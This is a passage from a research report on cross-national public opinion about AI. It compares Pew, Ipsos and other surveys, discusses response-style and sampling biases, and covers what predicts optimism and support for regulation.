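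The big change came earlier, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% to 52%, while the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. Most of the people who left the middle group seem to have become mainly concerned, though some of the change may come from differences in who was sampled.

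Many voters in India and Kenya have heard little of the argument about AI, and the large middle groups in both countries might shift towards concern as America's did. But the United States had unusually bad-tempered public debates about technology companies before ChatGPT appeared, and one country's experience is poor grounds for a prediction about Kenya.

Since 2023 the American total has barely moved, but the age groups have. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives these percentages for people who were mainly concerned:

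| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Over two years, concern among Americans under 30 rose by 16 points and the share who were mainly excited fell from 19% to 11%. They are now more worried than people aged 50 to 64. Expected job losses may be part of the reason. In 2026, 71% of all American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs.

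In several emerging economies, young adults were still much less worried than their elders in 2025. In Brazil, 32% of people under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 60% of those aged 50 and over. The American figures are a reason to doubt that opposition to AI in Brazil will fade as the generations change, since young Americans were also the least worried age group until recently.

Australia has moved further than the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence* reports that 64% of Australians say AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points since 2024. Lowy, a foreign policy think tank, asks people to weigh risks against benefits, while Pew asks them to weigh concern against excitement, so Lowy's figures aren't a continuation of Pew's series.

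There is much less recent evidence about emerging economies. Pew surveyed about three dozen countries for its 2026 work on international attitudes. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) uses that survey to report views of the two powers, but no results on AI seem to have been published. Gallup interviewed 143,000 people in 140 countries for the World Risk Poll during 2025, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high* covers climate change rather than AI. If Gallup also repeated its AI question, the answers from Tanzania and Kenya would show whether distrust there persisted after chatbots arrived.

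The regional barometers survey the same countries repeatedly, so they would be a natural place to look for such changes. Afrobarometer, which covers Africa, has begun to ask about digital life. *Connected and Concerned*, by its chief executive, Joseph Asunka, and his co-author English, summarizes what Afrobarometer has learned since 2024 about internet use, security and privacy. It reports that 52% of internet users in seven countries were worried about the security of their personal information online, but it describes no findings on attitudes to AI. Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026), based on the same seven-country telephone survey, is also about connectivity and digital safety.

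## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

In spring 2025, Ipsos (2025) found that 80% of its Indonesian respondents agreed that AI products and services made them excited. In the same few months, Pew's interviewers found that only 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited about AI. The two pollsters also rank countries differently on excitement. Ipsos puts Indonesians 46 points above Swedes, while Pew puts Swedes 8 points above Indonesians.

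The form of the question, the choice of respondents, answering habits, translation and fear of speaking freely could all contribute to contrasts like this one. For most of these factors, we can roughly estimate how much each could explain.

### Two statements or one choice

The same population can look very different under Ipsos's two separate statements and under Pew's single choice with a middle option, as these invented numbers for 100 people illustrate:

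| Feelings about AI | People | "Makes me excited" | "Makes me nervous" | Single choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excited only | 15 | Agree | Disagree | Mainly excited |
| Both, about equally | 45 | Agree | Agree | Equally both |
| Both, but more nervous | 15 | Agree | Agree | Mainly concerned |
| Nervous only | 15 | Disagree | Agree | Mainly concerned |
| Neither | 10 | Disagree | Disagree | Equally both |

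With two statements, 75% of these people are excited. With a single choice, only 15% are mainly excited, although nobody has changed their mind.

Subtracting the share of people who were nervous from the share who were excited in the Ipsos results gives the smallest possible share who were excited without being nervous. In Indonesia, 80% were excited and 43% were nervous, so at least 37% were excited without being nervous. These are the people one would most expect to tell Pew that they are mainly excited. If this minimum is no higher than the share who told Pew so, the form of the question could explain the whole difference between the two surveys.

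| Country | Excited (Ipsos) | Nervous (Ipsos) | Excited only, at least | Mainly excited (Pew) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 80 | 43 | 37 | 14 |
| South Korea | 69 | 40 | 29 | 22 |
| India | 65 | 65 | 0 | 16 |
| Mexico | 65 | 54 | 11 | 13 |
| Brazil | 57 | 46 | 11 | 10 |
| Japan | 46 | 29 | 17 | 16 |
| Germany | 45 | 46 | 0 | 17 |
| Sweden | 34 | 55 | 0 | 22 |

Ipsos and Pew surveyed 21 of the same countries in 2025. In 17 of them the minimum is no higher than Pew's figure, and in Brazil and Japan it is one point higher. Only the gaps in South Korea (7 points) and Indonesia (23 points) clearly need further explanation. In Indonesia, the form of the question could therefore account for up to 43 of the 66 points between the two results.

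Ipsos asked about AI products and Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the same Indonesian could tell Ipsos they were "not nervous" and tell Pew they were "mainly concerned." Finding out how common this is would require asking the same people both questions.

### People the panels miss

Coverage matters little in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online. Across the 14 high-income countries that both pollsters surveyed, the share who were mainly excited in Pew's survey was a median of about 27 points lower than the share who were excited in Ipsos's. In the seven emerging economies, the median gap was 48 points. The form of the question may explain some of the additional 21 points or so, because it has more effect where more people feel both excited and nervous, but the absence of some people from the panels is also a likely cause.

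In Indonesia, the Ipsos and Pew samples represent different populations. 91% of Ipsos's respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, while Pew found that 43% of Indonesian adults had heard nothing about it.

Suppose none of that 43% were mainly excited. Pew's mainly excited Indonesians would then make up about 25% of the remaining adults, still 12 points below the 37% minimum from Ipsos. Leaving out people who had never heard of AI would thus explain about half of the 23 points that the form of the question cannot explain.

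But Ipsos's respondents may be more like the 18% of Indonesians who had heard a lot about AI. Pew's total of 14% would result if 37% of that group and about 9% of other Indonesians were mainly excited. These numbers are believable, given that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot were mainly excited. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited, and an online panel is likely to include many of them. Coverage could therefore explain all of the remaining difference in Indonesia, although nobody has shown that it does.

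### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit that survey researchers call *acquiescence*. If this habit is more common in emerging economies, Ipsos would record more excitement about AI there even if people were no more excited than elsewhere.

Acquiescence differs a lot between countries. Tellis and Chandrasekaran (2010), in *Does Culture Matter?*, surveyed 5,569 people in 15 countries and found it strongest in Brazil and India. The opposite habit, disagreeing whatever the statement says, was strongest in the Netherlands and Japan. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarizes her earlier study of 26 countries, in which acquiescence was lowest in Japan, also low in northern and western Europe, and higher in most of Latin America.

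These differences appear to be fairly stable. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues report in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* that estimates of national acquiescence from different surveys correlate at between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the questions and respondents differed. They also describe a ten-country study in which Johnson and others gave people pairs of opposing statements and counted how often they agreed with both. People did this more in countries with low national income, which would exaggerate the enthusiasm of poorer countries.

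Politeness may be part of the reason. According to *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India*, Indians are less likely than Americans to disagree directly, and tend to soften or delay disagreement. But politeness can't be the whole reason, because *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016), which used data from 152,514 people in 22 countries, found habits of answering even in replies to factual questions.

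Ipsos' own *When difference doesn't mean different* (2026) describes "substantial and systematic differences in response styles between countries". These differences typically affect attitude questions that use rating scales, such as those in the AI Monitor.

The Monitor's two main items allow a rough check. Someone who agrees with everything agrees both that AI products are exciting and that they make her nervous, so she raises both figures equally. Subtracting nervousness from excitement removes most of her effect. These are the results for 2026:

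| Country | Excited | Excited minus nervous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 83 | +43 |
| Indonesia | 76 | +33 |
| India | 79 | +16 |
| Japan | 47 | +16 |
| Brazil | 52 | +11 |
| Germany | 37 | −4 |
| United States | 33 | −31 |

India leads Japan by 32 points on excitement, but the two are level after the subtraction. India's lead over Germany falls from 42 points to 20, while China's hardly changes, from 46 to 47. Acquiescence might therefore explain about half of India's lead over Germany and none of China's. This fits Tellis and Chandrasekaran's result for India and Harzing's finding that acquiescence in China is only medium.

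The subtraction probably corrects too much in India's case, because many Indians may truly feel both excited and nervous. Ipsos also asked in the 2025 Monitor whether companies should have to disclose that a product uses AI, and 79% of people agreed on average. India, at 67%, and Brazil, at 72%, were among the four countries with the lowest agreement, which suggests that people there aren't inclined to agree with everything.

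Indonesia's answers look more suspicious. Of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, Indonesia had the highest agreement on understanding AI, on being excited by it, on its benefits outweighing its drawbacks and on disclosure. Even so, 52% of Indonesian respondents disagreed that AI products made them nervous, so most did not simply agree with every statement.

Acquiescence may also be weaker in the panels than in these countries' general populations. *Clusters of cultures* notes that it is more common among older people and people with less education, and Ipsos's samples in many emerging economies underrepresent the less educated.

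### Better ways to check

The simplest improvement on subtracting one figure from another is for pollsters to add a *reversed item*, a statement with the opposite meaning, such as "AI products bore me". Anyone who agrees that AI products are both exciting and boring probably has a habit of agreeing, and the pollster can estimate how common that habit is in each country. Tellis and Chandrasekaran found that negatively worded items were the least affected by habits of answering and helped to predict which new products people would adopt.

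Another remedy is to have people rank answers by preference. In a follow-up study that Harzing describes, ranking removed both the tendency to agree and the tendency to choose extreme or middle points on a scale. Pew's question is close to a ranking of two feelings, so the tendency to agree should affect it far less than it affects the Ipsos items.

In Pew's survey, 55% of Japanese respondents chose the middle option, saying they were equally concerned and excited about AI. Some of them may lean one way but prefer not to say so, since Japan had the strongest preference for middle answers among the 26 countries in Harzing's study.

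*Anchoring vignettes* help pollsters adjust for people using the same words differently. A pollster describes an imaginary person, such as a woman who uses a chatbot every day and recommends it to her friends, and asks respondents how excited about AI she is. If most Indonesians call her "very excited" and most Germans call her "somewhat excited", the pollster knows that Indonesians use the stronger phrase more readily and can adjust respondents' ratings of themselves. Neither Ipsos nor Pew included vignettes with the questions compared here.

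Smith and colleagues compared two question formats across 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. When people agreed or disagreed with statements, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that value harmony and similarity to others. When people instead said how much they resembled a person in a short description, it was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance. Changing the format may therefore only change which countries look too positive.

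### Interviewers, translation and missing answers

People might try to please an interviewer at their door by sounding modern, and so claim more excitement about AI than they feel. That would raise Pew's excitement figures for Indonesia and India, so it can't explain why they are so low.

Studies disagree about whether acquiescence varies with how a survey is conducted. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites one researcher who found no difference between mail, telephone and face-to-face surveys, and two teams who found more acquiescence by telephone. If those two teams are right, interviewing would inflate agreement more in the rich countries, where Pew mostly telephoned, than in the poor ones. Either way, acquiescence should have little effect on questions that don't ask for agreement.

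Missing answers affect India's result much more than Indonesia's. Counting only people who gave one of the three answers raises the share who are mainly excited from 16% to 22% in India, but only from 14% to 15% in Indonesia.

The effect of translation is harder to estimate. In some languages, the usual word for "excited" may be closer to "interested", and many more people would agree that AI products interest them. But Ipsos also asked whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, a question that doesn't depend on how "excited" is translated. In 2025, 85% of Indonesians and 78% of Thais agreed, compared with 41% of the French and 40% of Canadians. Indonesians and Thais were also the most likely to say that AI products excite them, and Canadians the least likely. A single badly translated word is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between countries.

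### Fear of speaking freely

In China, people may also hide their opinions for fear of the consequences. Political scientists have tried to measure this with *list experiments*, in which respondents don't have to reveal their view on any one statement.

Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees, say, three harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. The other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers then compare this with the share who agree when asked directly.

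*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) reports four such experiments from an online survey in China. Support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower in the list experiments than when people were asked directly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that over 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments.

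Concealment on this scale seems unlikely for AI products, because saying that a chatbot makes you nervous is not a criticism of the party. In fact, 40% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous. Some people may still feel that enthusiasm is the safer answer, since the government promotes AI as a national goal. But even if China's 2026 figure for excitement were 25 points too high, the true figure would be 58%, still above the 32-country average and 25 points above the United States.

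Questions about the government's own role come much closer to asking Chinese citizens what they think of the party. A direct survey could therefore give badly misleading results about whether they trust their government to regulate AI, or whether they think it should sign a treaty that holds back Chinese companies.

Even people who aren't afraid can change their answers to sound more respectable. Tellis and Chandrasekaran found this tendency strongest in Singapore and Italy. In the 2025 Monitor, Singapore had the highest trust in government to regulate AI, at 81%, but Italy's was only 50%, so a wish to look respectable doesn't produce high trust by itself.

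### What survives

The best test is to see where the Ipsos and Pew surveys agree once both count worry as well as enthusiasm. For Ipsos, this means subtracting the share of people who are nervous from the share who are excited, and for Pew, subtracting the share who are mainly concerned from the share who are mainly excited. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, these balances correlate at about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the excitement figures alone. South Korea is in the top two in both surveys, and the United States, Canada and Australia are in the bottom five in both. The pessimism of these three English-speaking countries is therefore one of the best-supported findings in the literature.

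The median balance is higher in emerging economies than in high-income countries in both surveys, but the gap is about 21 points in the Ipsos survey and only 2 points in Pew's. A 2-point gap across seven countries as different as Brazil and India could easily disappear if the list of countries changed slightly.

Answers to a third kind of question give some support to the larger gap. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional data from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, on whether 40,960 people in 24 countries thought AI was good or bad for humanity. Opinion was most favorable in the countries they call religious-traditional. Religious and traditional values are generally more common in poorer countries, so this result somewhat supports Ipsos's.

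Political scientists face the same difficulty with much better-tested questions. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) reports that formal tests have repeatedly rejected the assumption that people with the same attitude give the same answers in every country. It advises readers to treat countries' scores on social liberalism as a ranking rather than a measurement. These tests need several questions about the same attitude, so researchers can't run them on a single question about AI.

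The paper also finds that comparisons between groups within a country are less prone to this problem than comparisons between countries. For example, young and old Brazilians answer the same translated question from the same pollster, so translation and national habits of answering are much less likely to explain why their views of AI differ.

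## What goes with optimism, within countries and between them

In Ipsos's surveys, people with higher incomes are more positive about AI than people with lower incomes, yet people in richer countries are less positive than people in poorer ones. Both could be true if, for example, 60% of low earners and 80% of high earners in a poor country liked AI, compared with 20% of low earners and 40% of high earners in a rich country. High earners would be more positive within each country, but even the poor country's low earners would be more positive than the rich country's high earners.

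Low personal income is therefore a bad explanation for why Indonesians are more enthusiastic than Canadians. The cause is more likely to be something people in a country share, such as its economy, government or newspapers, or the way they answer surveys. Assuming that a difference between groups must also hold between the individuals in them is known as the *ecological fallacy*. A government that made this mistake would expect the most enthusiasm for AI from its poorest voters, who are probably the least enthusiastic.

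### Opinion in 20 economies before ChatGPT

*Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analyzes a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Pew asked whether AI had been mostly good or bad for society. Among respondents who chose one of those answers, 65% said good. The share was highest in India, at 84.5%, followed by Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and lowest in France, at 43%.

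National income explains little of this ranking. Brazil (55%) and Malaysia (54%) were close to the United States (56%) and Germany (54%), and four of the five highest-ranked economies were rich.

Rice and Wu also estimated how the chance of saying "good" varies with each trait among people in the same economy who are alike in the other traits.

| Difference between two people | Change in the chance of saying "good" (points) |
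| --- | --- |
| One step more positive about science's effect on society (three steps) | +11.2 |
| One point more trust in institutions (scale of 1 to 4) | +10.2 |
| Man rather than woman | +8.3 |
| Thinks government spending on research is worthwhile | +7.5 |
| One unit more education (standardized scale) | +2.8 |
| One unit more religious (standardized scale) | −3.5 |
| Ten years older | about −1 |

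India departs from these averages. More educated Indians were slightly less likely than other Indians to think AI good for society, whereas in most rich economies more educated people tended to have a better opinion of AI.

Traits like these seem to explain little of why Indians like AI more than Germans do. When Rice and Wu allow for them, India's lead over Germany shrinks only from 26 points to 22, and its lead over the United States grows. Gillespie and colleagues had a similar result when they allowed for age and education.

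Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. Country of residence explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in people's answers. India and France differed by 41 points, but even in France more than two in five people took the favorable side.

Flanders and Nungsari cite another analysis of this size, Wang's *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 20 Countries* (2025), which also found that personal traits and country features both matter.

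### Faith in science and the World Values Survey

The most detailed study since ChatGPT appeared is the October 2026 preprint by Flanders and Nungsari. It uses World Values Survey data from fieldwork that began in 2024 or 2025. About 47% of the 40,960 people surveyed in 24 countries said AI is good for humanity, 35% said it is bad, and 12% had not heard of AI. Most of the rest did not know.

The first analysis used a statistical model to predict each person's answer from their answers to 287 other questions, none of them about AI. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model correctly identifies which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful question for the prediction was whether science and technology make the world better. It ranked among the ten most useful questions in at least some versions of the model for all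 24 countries, and no other question came close to that.

Rice and Wu found nearly the same thing in a different survey from about five years earlier, so this is probably the most reliable result on who likes AI within a country. It also suggests that much of the opinion pollsters record about AI reflects older opinions about progress. Someone who thinks well of vaccines and smartphones may say that AI is good for humanity without having a view on how fast a few companies should build more powerful models.

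Flanders and Nungsari then sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions on AI, and compared those opinions across the groups. Among people who had an opinion, the share who thought AI good ranged from 49.1% in a group of religious social traditionalists to 62.2% in a group of secular people with liberal views on private life. But three other religious groups were above 60%, and group membership explained less than 1% of the variation in answers, so people's general values are a very poor predictor of whether they like AI.

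They also sorted the countries by their people's values, again without using opinions on AI. The table's last column is a rough calculation from the two columns before it.

| Group of countries | Gave an opinion, rather than "not heard of AI" (%) | AI is good, among those with an opinion (%) | AI is good, among both (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious and traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 82.5 | 65.7 | 54 |
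| Mixed: Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 87.0 | 57.3 | 50 |
| Secular and liberal: Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 94.2 | 61.0 | 57 |

The religious and traditional countries are the most favorable to AI, although their people have the least faith in science of the three groups of countries. Within countries, however, more religious people were less favorable to AI than their compatriots in Rice and Wu's data.

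Optimism about science is most strongly linked to favorable views of AI in the secular countries, where people one standard deviation more optimistic about science are about 14 points more likely to think AI good, compared with 8 points in the mixed group. Flanders and Nungsari found no clear relationship in the four religious and traditional countries. When they trained the model on the other 23 countries and tested it on each of these four in turn, it predicted people's views of AI barely better than guessing. What makes people favorable to AI in these four countries, which include Indonesia and Egypt, remains unknown.

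The table offers little support for a general gap between rich and poor countries. The first two groups consist almost entirely of emerging economies, and with countries weighted equally, together they average about 60%, one point below the mostly rich third group. The four most favorable countries stand out from other emerging economies as much as from rich countries. If people who have not heard of AI are included, the secular countries move to the top, but not having heard of AI is not the same as viewing it unfavorably.

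Flanders and Nungsari's preprint is not peer-reviewed. They call their analysis exploratory and relied heavily on AI tools to develop it. They could not check whether the question means the same thing in every language, and membership in the eleven groups depends a good deal on technical choices. The importance of faith in science held up in every check they made, but most of their more detailed results did not.

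### Expected economic gain, catching up and growth

People may like AI because they expect it to make their country richer. Ipsos observed in 2025 that excitement about AI and hope for the economy tend to go together.

In Google's survey, the share of people leaning towards excitement and the share expecting AI to create jobs correlate at roughly 0.7 across the 13 countries shown earlier. Japan is the main exception, and excluding it raises the correlation to about 0.9. Hardly any other factor correlates so closely with excitement.

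But as with Ipsos's results, people who like AI may answer both questions favorably. A better test would ask people how they expect the economy to do before anyone mentions AI, then check whether the hopeful ones like AI more. South Africa, where most people leaned towards excitement but expected AI to eliminate jobs, also counts against the explanation.

A related idea is that people welcome AI more where they have more catching up to do. In the UNDP survey, people in less developed countries were much more likely than people in the most developed ones to expect to use AI within a year. Ipsos similarly suggests in its 2026 report that people who want change welcome AI, while people who are content with the status quo have more to lose. This would explain why people are enthusiastic in countries with long queues at clinics and why the well-off can be wary. But it would also predict enthusiasm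 in Kenya and Tanzania, where most people in the 2021 World Risk Poll expected harm from AI. If new surveys still find such distrust there, now that chatbots are cheap and common, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

Recent growth, as distinct from expected growth, may explain some optimism, because people whose lives have improved quickly alongside new technology may trust the next one. This fits China and, in Rice and Wu's data, India, Taiwan and South Korea, but it fits Europe badly. By 2020 Poland's economy had grown fast for three decades and Italy's had hardly grown for two, yet 70% of Italians thought AI was good for society, compared with 54% of Poles. Neither Rice and Wu nor any of the other studies described here measured growth directly, so the evidence for this explanation is limited to conflicting examples like these.

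### Trust in government and democracy

Ipsos's AI Monitor (2025) tested whether people are nervous about AI because they don't trust their government to regulate it. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, which Ipsos thinks could explain some of their nervousness. Trust was also high in many of the countries most excited about AI.

The relationship also appears within countries. In the table from Rice and Wu, one more point of trust in institutions, on a scale of 1 to 4, raises the chance of a favorable opinion by about 10 percentage points. Their measure averages trust in the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders, and trust in business leaders mattered most. A full-point difference in average trust between two countries would be large, but it would produce only a quarter of the gap between India and France, even if trust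 worked between countries as it does within them.

Trust also had no clear effect within India, Taiwan or South Korea, three of the four economies most favorable to AI. Flanders and Nungsari found that, once their model controlled for its other variables, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could predict an unfavorable view of AI.

These results may be mixed partly because people can welcome AI for opposite reasons. Some trust the authorities to manage it well, while others distrust officials, judges or moderators so much that they would prefer a machine. Flanders and Nungsari describe both possibilities but cannot separate them, since the World Values Survey has no question on whether people want AI to replace anyone.

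Nigeria may be an example of the second kind. Most respondents there in Google's survey leaned towards excitement about AI, but only a minority had much confidence in their government to oversee it. A government in that position could not assume that because its people like AI, they would trust the government to manage or limit it.

Another explanation is the political system itself, rather than how much people trust it. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares the averages for the 47 countries surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. The less democratic a country is, the more its people accept and trust AI. The index alone accounts for about half of the variation in acceptance between countries.

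Kiss and Rosa-García confirmed that people in emerging economies report more acceptance of AI and trust in it. Adding the democracy index to their calculation reduced the emerging economies' lead by 35% to 40%. The relationship remained when they left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also remained when they used democracy scores from 2017, so recent effects of AI on politics can't fully explain it.

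One suggested explanation for optimism about AI in authoritarian countries is that people who are used to unexplained decisions may mind less when a machine makes them. People may also learn to defer to authority, or come to defend the system they live under. A simpler possibility is that people think it safer to praise a technology the government promotes.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which other factors the calculation includes. With no other factors, a country five points more democratic scores about 0.7 points lower on acceptance and 0.9 lower on trust, on scales from 1 to 7. After Kiss and Rosa-García allow for income, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI, the difference falls to about 0.2 for both, and for trust it is no longer distinguishable from chance. Their sample of 47 countries is also small for the full calculation, which has eleven factors. Their working paper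 has not been peer reviewed.

Some countries, such as India and South Korea, do not fit either. Both hold competitive elections, yet their people are among the most positive about AI in several surveys. Kiss and Rosa-García had only national averages, so they could not test whether, within a country, the people who care most about democracy are also the most wary of AI. If those people were no warier than anyone else, the proposed mechanisms would look much less likely.

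### Age, work and use of AI

Ipsos compared excitement about AI with each country's median age in 2025 and concluded that age was not the main reason for the greater excitement in emerging economies, even though their populations tend to be young and young people are often keener on AI.

The effect of age within countries is too small to explain the differences between them. In Rice and Wu's data, a country whose people were on average 20 years younger would be only about 2 points more favorable. Age matters more in some countries today, such as Brazil, where people aged 50 and over were 28 points more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned in Pew's 2025 survey. But even there, shifting 20 of every 100 adults from the younger group to the older one would make the country only about 6 points more concerned. Younger people are also not always more optimistic. Older Malaysians were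 more favorable than younger ones in 2020, and Americans under 30 have recently become more concerned than those aged 50 to 64.

The kind of work people do might matter more. Chatbots are best at writing, programming and clerical tasks, and a larger share of workers do these tasks in rich countries than in poor ones. A farmer in Bihar may therefore be more likely than an accountant in Toronto to see AI as a source of free advice rather than as competition.

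If so, people in rich countries should be the most likely to expect AI to replace them, but in the AI Monitor Thais and Indians expected this far more often than the Dutch did. Ipsos's panels in emerging economies are urban and educated, so many respondents there probably do office work themselves. They expect a great deal of change and are enthusiastic anyway. None of the studies described here measures how exposed each country's jobs are, so the explanation hasn't been properly tested. A natural test would be to compare people in the same occupation across countries. If Indian and Canadian accountants differ as much in their views of AI as Indians and Canadians in general, the mix of jobs can't explain the difference between the two countries.

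Experience with AI seems at first to be a more promising explanation. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies use AI more at work, report more training in it and say they have already benefited more from it. Kiss and Rosa-García found that democracy alone explains 49% of the differences between countries in acceptance of AI. This rises to 88% when they add how much people say they know about AI, how able they feel to use it and how many have had training.

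A figure as high as 88% warrants some suspicion. People rated their own knowledge and ability, usually on the same kinds of scales they used to rate their trust, so a tendency to agree with survey statements would raise both ratings. People who already like AI also have more reason to learn about it.

There is better evidence that using AI can't be the original cause of optimism. Rice and Wu found 84.5% of Indians favorable to AI nearly three years before ChatGPT existed. The UNDP survey reached more people without internet access than Gillespie and colleagues did, and it found that people in the least developed group of countries were less likely to have used AI in the past month than people in the most developed group. The heavy use of AI at work reported in emerging economies may be true mostly of people who join online panels.

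More knowledge doesn't reliably make people less worried. GovAI's research review *What does the public think about AI* notes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about particular risks and uses. If employers in Jakarta and Nairobi introduce AI widely over the next few years, people there may become both more enthusiastic about AI and more supportive of rules for it.

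### News coverage and ideas about machines

News coverage could explain why whole countries differ, since people in one country tend to hear the same stories. Of these studies, only Rice and Wu estimate its effect, and they find a small one. People who often saw news about science were about 5 points more likely to think AI is good for society than people who never did. The relationship was statistically significant in only three of the 20 economies.

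But Rice and Wu could only measure how much science news people saw, not whether stories about AI were hopeful or alarming. Someone who reads every day about chatbots replacing graduates sees a lot of news, but little that is encouraging. To test the explanation, researchers would have to rate the tone of AI coverage in many countries over several years and see whether opinion changes after the tone does. If opinion usually changed first, editors would be responding to their readers' views.

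The oldest explanation is cultural. Japanese people are sometimes said to accept robots easily because the Shinto tradition allows that objects can have spirits, whereas Christianity draws a sharp line between people and things. Rice and Wu cite some support for this from a study by Ikari and others, which found that more religious people showed less moral concern for robots in the United States but more in Japan. Yet Japan is now one of the less enthusiastic countries in Google's survey, so moral concern for robots may have little to do with excitement about chatbots.

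A broader claim about East Asia is no better supported. In the pre-ChatGPT, eight-country survey reported in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, only 18% to 23% of people in South Korea, Australia, Canada, France and the United States expected AI to be mostly good for society, compared with 37% to 51% in Brazil, India and Nigeria. Pew found 78% of South Koreans favorable at about the same time. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because the eight-country survey let people say that it would depend on what happens, and 41% of all respondents chose that option. Kiss and Rosa-García tested another cultural trait, how individualistic each country is, and it made little difference to their results.

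The best evidence that culture matters comes from questions about particular jobs. Dong and Conway (2026) asked 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries, about AI as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. The researchers hypothesized that people fear AI in a job when they think the job needs a human quality that AI lacks. Someone who thinks a judge must above all be fair may accept an AI judge if she believes machines can be fair, but someone who thinks a judge needs compassion may be horrified. People in different countries expect different things of a judge and have different views of what AI can do. The researchers predicted in advance that these two differences together would explain where fear is highest, and the results matched the prediction.

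This test is more careful than most of the others because the researchers committed to a prediction before they saw the data. But it covers only fear of AI in six specific roles. It is still unclear whether the same explanation applies to general excitement about AI or to views on how powerful AI should become.

Opinion on AI may also change faster than culture does. In 2020, Italians were 16 points more likely than Germans to think AI good for society. By 2025, half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 29% of Germans. Pew surveyed both countries by telephone both times but asked different questions, so part of the reversal may come from the wording. But if most of it is real, neither religion nor the age of the population can have caused it, since neither changed much in those five years, while the news and politics did and people first tried chatbots.

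## Surveys and experiments that ask about limits directly

The most direct evidence on pauses and caps comes from polls of Americans. In emerging economies, researchers have mostly asked milder questions, such as whether AI needs regulation, whom people trust to regulate it, and what an international agreement should contain. Few people who oppose regulating AI at all would support a cap, so support for a cap is unlikely to be much higher than support for regulation and could be far lower.

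### Wanting regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 members of online panels in seven countries, who rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country. It was highest in China (5.59), followed by Britain (5.54), the United States (5.40), Germany (5.30), Brazil (5.28), South Africa (5.07) and India (4.77).

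China and India had two of the highest figures for excitement in the 2026 AI Monitor, but they are at opposite ends of this list. The four emerging economies average about 5.2 and the three rich countries about 5.4, a small difference on a seven-point scale. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because respondents in India and Brazil have a strong tendency to agree with statements, which would raise their scores. The result fits Gillespie and colleagues' finding that 70% of people across 47 countries think AI needs regulation.

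Within countries, support for regulation was higher among people who see AI as risky and people who know more about it. It also rose with age, education and income. Neither trust in the government nor being on the political left or right made a clear difference.

Agreeing that AI requires regulation costs a respondent nothing, because the statement mentions no drawback. English, Posthofen and colleagues, of the polling company YouGov, asked a harder question in late 2025. People chose between effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and free development with a less regulated industry. These are some of the results, in percent:

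| Country | Regulate, even if it slows AI | Develop freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 78 | 8 |
| Australia | 76 | 10 |
| Spain | 73 | 16 |
| United States | 71 | 14 |
| Germany | 59 | 19 |
| Romania | 55 | 20 |

Spaniards had the most positive feelings about AI in YouGov's survey, with 37% positive and 20% negative, yet nearly three-quarters chose regulation. Germans had evenly split feelings and chose regulation less often. At least in Spain, then, liking AI is compatible with accepting slower development. But YouGov asked this question only in Europe, North America and Australia, and slower development was a side effect of the regulation rather than its purpose.

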